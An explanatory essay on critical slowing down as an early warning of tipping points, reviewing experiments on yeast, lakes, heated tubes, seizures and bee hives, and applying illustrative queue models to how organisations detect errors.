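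For any positive $m$, the stable resting point is $\sqrt{m}$. If a small disturbance moves $x$ a distance $u$ from that point, then $du/dt = -2\sqrt{m}\,u - u^2$. The last term is tiny when $u$ is small, so the disturbance shrinks at a rate of $2\sqrt{m}$. The recovery time, which is how long the disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size, is therefore $1/(2\sqrt{m})$.

The system also has an unstable resting point at $-\sqrt{m}$. If $x$ falls below it, $x$ keeps falling. As conditions worsen, $m$ shrinks and the two resting points move towards each other. They meet when $m$ reaches zero. Once $m$ is negative, the system has no resting point and collapses. Mathematicians call this tipping point a saddle-node or fold bifurcation.

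| Conditions $m$ | Stable point | Recovery time | Variance, compared with $m = 1$ | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 |

The last two columns show how slower recovery affects ordinary measurements, assuming that small random shocks keep hitting the system. If each shock takes longer to fade, the effects of more shocks overlap and the variance grows, much as slower detection raises the error stock under Little's law. Successive measurements also become more strongly correlated, because more of each shock's effect remains from one to the next. The table gives this autocorrelation for measurements one unit of time apart.

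Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, call a 2009 paper by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues foundational because it identified such patterns as possible warnings in a wide variety of systems. The patterns are appealing because a researcher can look for them without knowing the equation. But the warning comes late, since recovery time has only doubled when $m$ has fallen from 1 to 0.25, three-quarters of the way to collapse.

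### Yeast, a lake and a heated tube

Laboratory yeast provides some of the best evidence. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* explains that yeast cells cooperate to break down the sucrose they live on, so a dense population can thrive where a sparse one dies out. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew many replicate populations and mapped the conditions under which they survived. The populations' fluctuations became larger and lasted longer near the tipping point, as the theory predicts.

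The experimenters controlled the yeast's death rate by diluting the cultures. In a later experiment, reported in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, yeast survived at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. The paper's model put the tipping point at about 1,505, but measurements became noisier near it, so the researchers had to watch for longer. *Critical slowing down provides advance warning of population collapse*, a conference abstract, describes tests in which either the death rate rose or the food supply shrank. The warning signals preceded collapse in both cases, but how early they appeared depended on the environment and on how fast it worsened.

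In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on a whole lake. Small fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young bass, which began to eat the small fish as they grew. By August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass already dominated.

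Carpenter and colleagues measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, in both lakes over three summers. In 2009, more than a year before the change was complete, the variance in chlorophyll in the altered lake at times rose far above the other lake's, and the altered lake's estimated rate of recovery fell close to zero. They describe their conditions as ideal, since they changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a second lake for comparison. They did not test whether anyone could have reversed the change after seeing the warning.

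The amount of warning depends on how fast conditions change. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, blew air through a one-metre tube past an electrically heated wire mesh. At a heater power of about 600 watts, the air in the tube began to oscillate violently, a problem that can destroy rocket engines. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations began, but variance rose only at about the time they started. The faster the researchers turned up the voltage, the less warning they had.

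In all of these experiments, the researchers had good reason to expect a sudden change and knew what was pushing the system towards it. In an ordinary office, nobody knows whether to expect a sudden change or what would be pushing the office towards one.

### False alarms and missed collapses

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that researchers make a mistake when they look for warning signs only in systems that they already know collapsed. A similar mistake led to a conviction that the California Supreme Court reversed in 1968. An expert had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the lower courts took this as proof of guilt, even though several people in a large city might match.

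Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards a tipping point. In 266 runs the population died out by chance. These populations were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, because a population that dies by chance has to make an unusually long run away from its normal size. These rises were real, but they did not indicate an approaching tipping point. Anyone who searched the records of the Post Office or NASA for slowing detection would face the same problem, because they would have chosen those organisations for having failed.

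Collapse and slowing down can also occur separately. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model in which a population's variance falls before it collapses, and they point out that a large enough external shock can change a system without any warning. Recovery can slow in systems that change smoothly and never collapse. Kefi and colleagues (2013) argue that slowing down indicates growing sensitivity to disturbance in general and isn't specific to tipping points. This weaker reading is still useful for an organisation, because growing sensitivity is a problem even if no collapse follows.

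A warning would help people with epilepsy, because seizures are sudden. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) looked for these signals in 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 people, covering 105 seizures. They compared the hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, then repeated the comparison with shuffled seizure times to estimate the effect of chance. Only about one in seven recording sites showed a clearer difference with the real times than with the shuffled ones, and most of those pointed to faster recovery before a seizure. Both signals also followed a daily rhythm, which Wilkat and colleagues link to sleeping and waking. Office work has cycles too, such as the end of the financial year, which could create or hide a trend in detection latency.

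Researchers may also measure the wrong part of a system. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) analyse measurements that mix the part losing stability with parts that remain stable. Suppose, in the equation above, that the stable parts add a constant variance ten times as large as that of $x$ when $m$ is 1. The measured variance then doesn't rise by half until $m$ is about 0.02, when the system has almost collapsed, whereas without the stable parts it would have risen by half when $m$ reached 0.44. They conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety. A company that averages detection latency over all its work could similarly miss a breakdown in how it checks contracts.

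*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical test on ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. All five colonies treated against a parasitic mite survived, while four of the five untreated colonies collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November 2018.

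The table shows how well each signal separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later collapsed, but they also rose in healthy ones. The simplest measure, mean temperature, did best, yet an alert based on it would also have gone off in all five healthy hives. Ten hives are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and Proverbio and colleagues think an imperfect alert a month early might still help a beekeeper. But in their simulations, the signals became statistically detectable only after about 1,600 days of data, far longer than a colony's yearly cycle.

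Proverbio and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether a system can have a tipping point, whether anyone could detect the warning signs in realistic data, and whether those signs would predict collapse better than simpler measures. The same distinctions are useful for detection latency.

### How latency differs from recovery time

Detection latency covers only part of the time needed to recover from an error. In the payroll case, the care-home company still had to correct the rule and repay the workers after it recognised the mistake. Latency also describes how long one error goes undetected, whereas critical slowing down describes how long a whole system takes to return to normal. In error checking, the closest equivalent is how long the error stock takes to return to its usual level after a burst of errors.

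In the two-rate model, recovery time equals mean latency, because people find a fixed share of the undetected errors each month. But the model has no tipping point. However weak review becomes, the number of undetected errors settles at a new level, because the harm they cause eventually reveals them. Latency can therefore rise a long way without leading to collapse.

The analogy holds only if checking has a limit beyond which the feedback that controls the stock fails. Reviewers' limited time might impose such a limit.

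### A model of limited review capacity

The following model is an illustration and does not come from data on any organisation. Let $x$ be the error stock, $a$ the number of new errors a month and $R$ the most errors that reviewers can find in a month. The more errors there are, the more reviewers find, up to that limit:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - \frac{Rx}{K + x}$$

Here $K$ is the stock at which reviewers find errors at half their maximum rate. The stock is steady when reviewers find errors as fast as new ones arrive, which happens at $x = aK/(R-a)$. Dividing this stock by the inflow gives a mean latency of $K/(R-a)$. Treating a small disturbance as in the first equation gives a recovery time of $RK/(R-a)^2$. The table uses $R = 100$ and $K = 50$.

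| New errors a month | Error stock | Mean latency | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 80 | 200 | 2.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 90 | 450 | 5 months | 50 months |

Suppose a bad software release adds 20 extra errors. If 50 new errors normally arrive each month, reviewers find about 58 a month instead of 50 because there are more to find, and they clear the extra errors in a few months. If 90 arrive each month, reviewers are already working near their limit, so they find only about 90.4 instead of 90, and the extra errors take years to clear. If arrivals reach 100 a month, the number of undetected errors grows without end.

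In this model, rising latency is a weak warning of breakdown, because it grows only fivefold in the table while recovery time grows 25-fold. The ratio of inflow to capacity is a simpler warning. A manager who knew that 90 errors were arriving each month and that reviewers could find at most 100 could see the danger without measuring latency, much as mean temperature was more useful to the beekeepers than variance. But the manager would first have to estimate the inflow.

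Even then, the breakdown is gradual. At an inflow of 110 a month, the stock eventually grows by about ten errors a month, and cutting the inflow to 80 would in time bring it back to 200. A tipping point like the one in the first equation needs some feedback through which the problem makes itself worse.

Undetected errors could do that if people build on them. If each has a 5% chance per month of causing a new one, for example because someone copies a wrong figure into another report, this adds $0.05x$ to the inflow.

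| New errors a month, apart from copied ones | Error stock | Mean latency | Recovery time | Stock above which errors multiply out of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56 | 1.1 months | 2.5 months | 894 |
| 60 | 91 | 1.4 months | 5 months | 659 |
| 70 | 200 | 2.5 months | 33 months | 350 |

The tipping point now comes at an inflow of about 71 a month instead of 100. Once the stock has passed 900, cutting the inflow back to 50 no longer reverses the collapse, because reviewers can't find errors as fast as people copy them. As the tipping point approaches, recovery time grows without limit, but mean latency only roughly triples, to about 3.2 months. A company whose latency rose from 1.1 months to 2.5 might reasonably think its problem was manageable.

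Discovery through harm has the opposite effect and prevents collapse. With the harm rate of 0.1 a month added to the original capacity model, and no copying, the error stock always settles at a stable level, because the people harmed find a larger share of the errors as the inflow rises. At an inflow of 90 errors a month, the stock settles at 150, and harm reveals 15 of the 90 found each month. At an inflow of 200, twice the most that reviewers can find, it settles at about 1,050, and harm reveals about 105 of the 200. Mean latency is then about 5.2 months.

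If both effects occur, a tipping point exists only when undetected errors produce new ones faster than harm reveals old ones. Which is faster probably varies a lot between kinds of work. An error in software that other programs reuse could spread quickly and unnoticed, whereas a wrong payslip rarely causes another, and the person affected soon notices it.

### When the workload grows too fast

The theory also assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Otherwise the system doesn't have time to settle, and measurements of it reflect earlier conditions. *No warning for slow transitions*, by van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, adds that records must be long enough to capture how fast the system responds.

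Organisations that adopt AI may not meet these requirements. If the inflow of errors in the original capacity model grew by 9% a month, like the volume of code at the firm He and colleagues studied, it would double from 50 to 100 a month in about eight months. In a step-by-step calculation, the errors found at the end of that period had lasted about 1.3 months on average, up from 1 month at the start. Latency figures are so noisy that nobody would notice a rise that small, even though the inflow had reached the reviewers' limit.

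Slow growth helps detection but raises the other difficulty. At an inflow of 90, the modelled recovery time is 50 months, so a company would need many years of steady records to measure it from ordinary fluctuations. Its staff, software and definition of an error would all have changed by then.

### Testing the model on a real organisation

The capacity model assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the reviewers' limit is fixed. But managers hire people, pay for overtime or tell reviewers to concentrate on the riskiest work, and any of these could move the limit before the workload reaches it. If reviewers respond to pressure by approving work faster, their limit could fall as the workload rises. The model also doesn't cover the editor who opens fewer files after each quiet month, because she checks less without being short of time.

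Planted errors offer a direct test. In the original capacity model, reviewers would find 63% of planted errors within a month at an inflow of 50, 33% at 80 and 18% at 90. Several results would count against the model:

- Reviewers catch the same share of planted errors in busy months as in quiet ones, which would suggest that they are nowhere near a limit.
- Latency jumps after a decision, such as dropping a second review, while the workload stays the same.
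- Latency rises while reviewers have time to spare, in which case the likelier cause is that they can no longer recognise the errors.
- The workload passes the estimated limit and latency levels off, perhaps because harm is revealing what reviewers miss.

Even if the model passed these tests, they would show only that reviewers have a limit. A company would still have to find out whether undetected errors cause new ones. It could trace a sample of old errors through its documents and count how many new errors each had caused before anyone found it. If that number was close to zero, the company could still be losing control of its work, but it would have no reason to expect a sudden collapse.

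Predicting collapse would take more than one company's history. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many replicates, which avoid the bias of studying only the failures. A firm with hundreds of similar branches could come closest to such an experiment. It could record latency and inflow in every branch from the start, then check whether detection had slowed more in the branches that later broke down than in the others.
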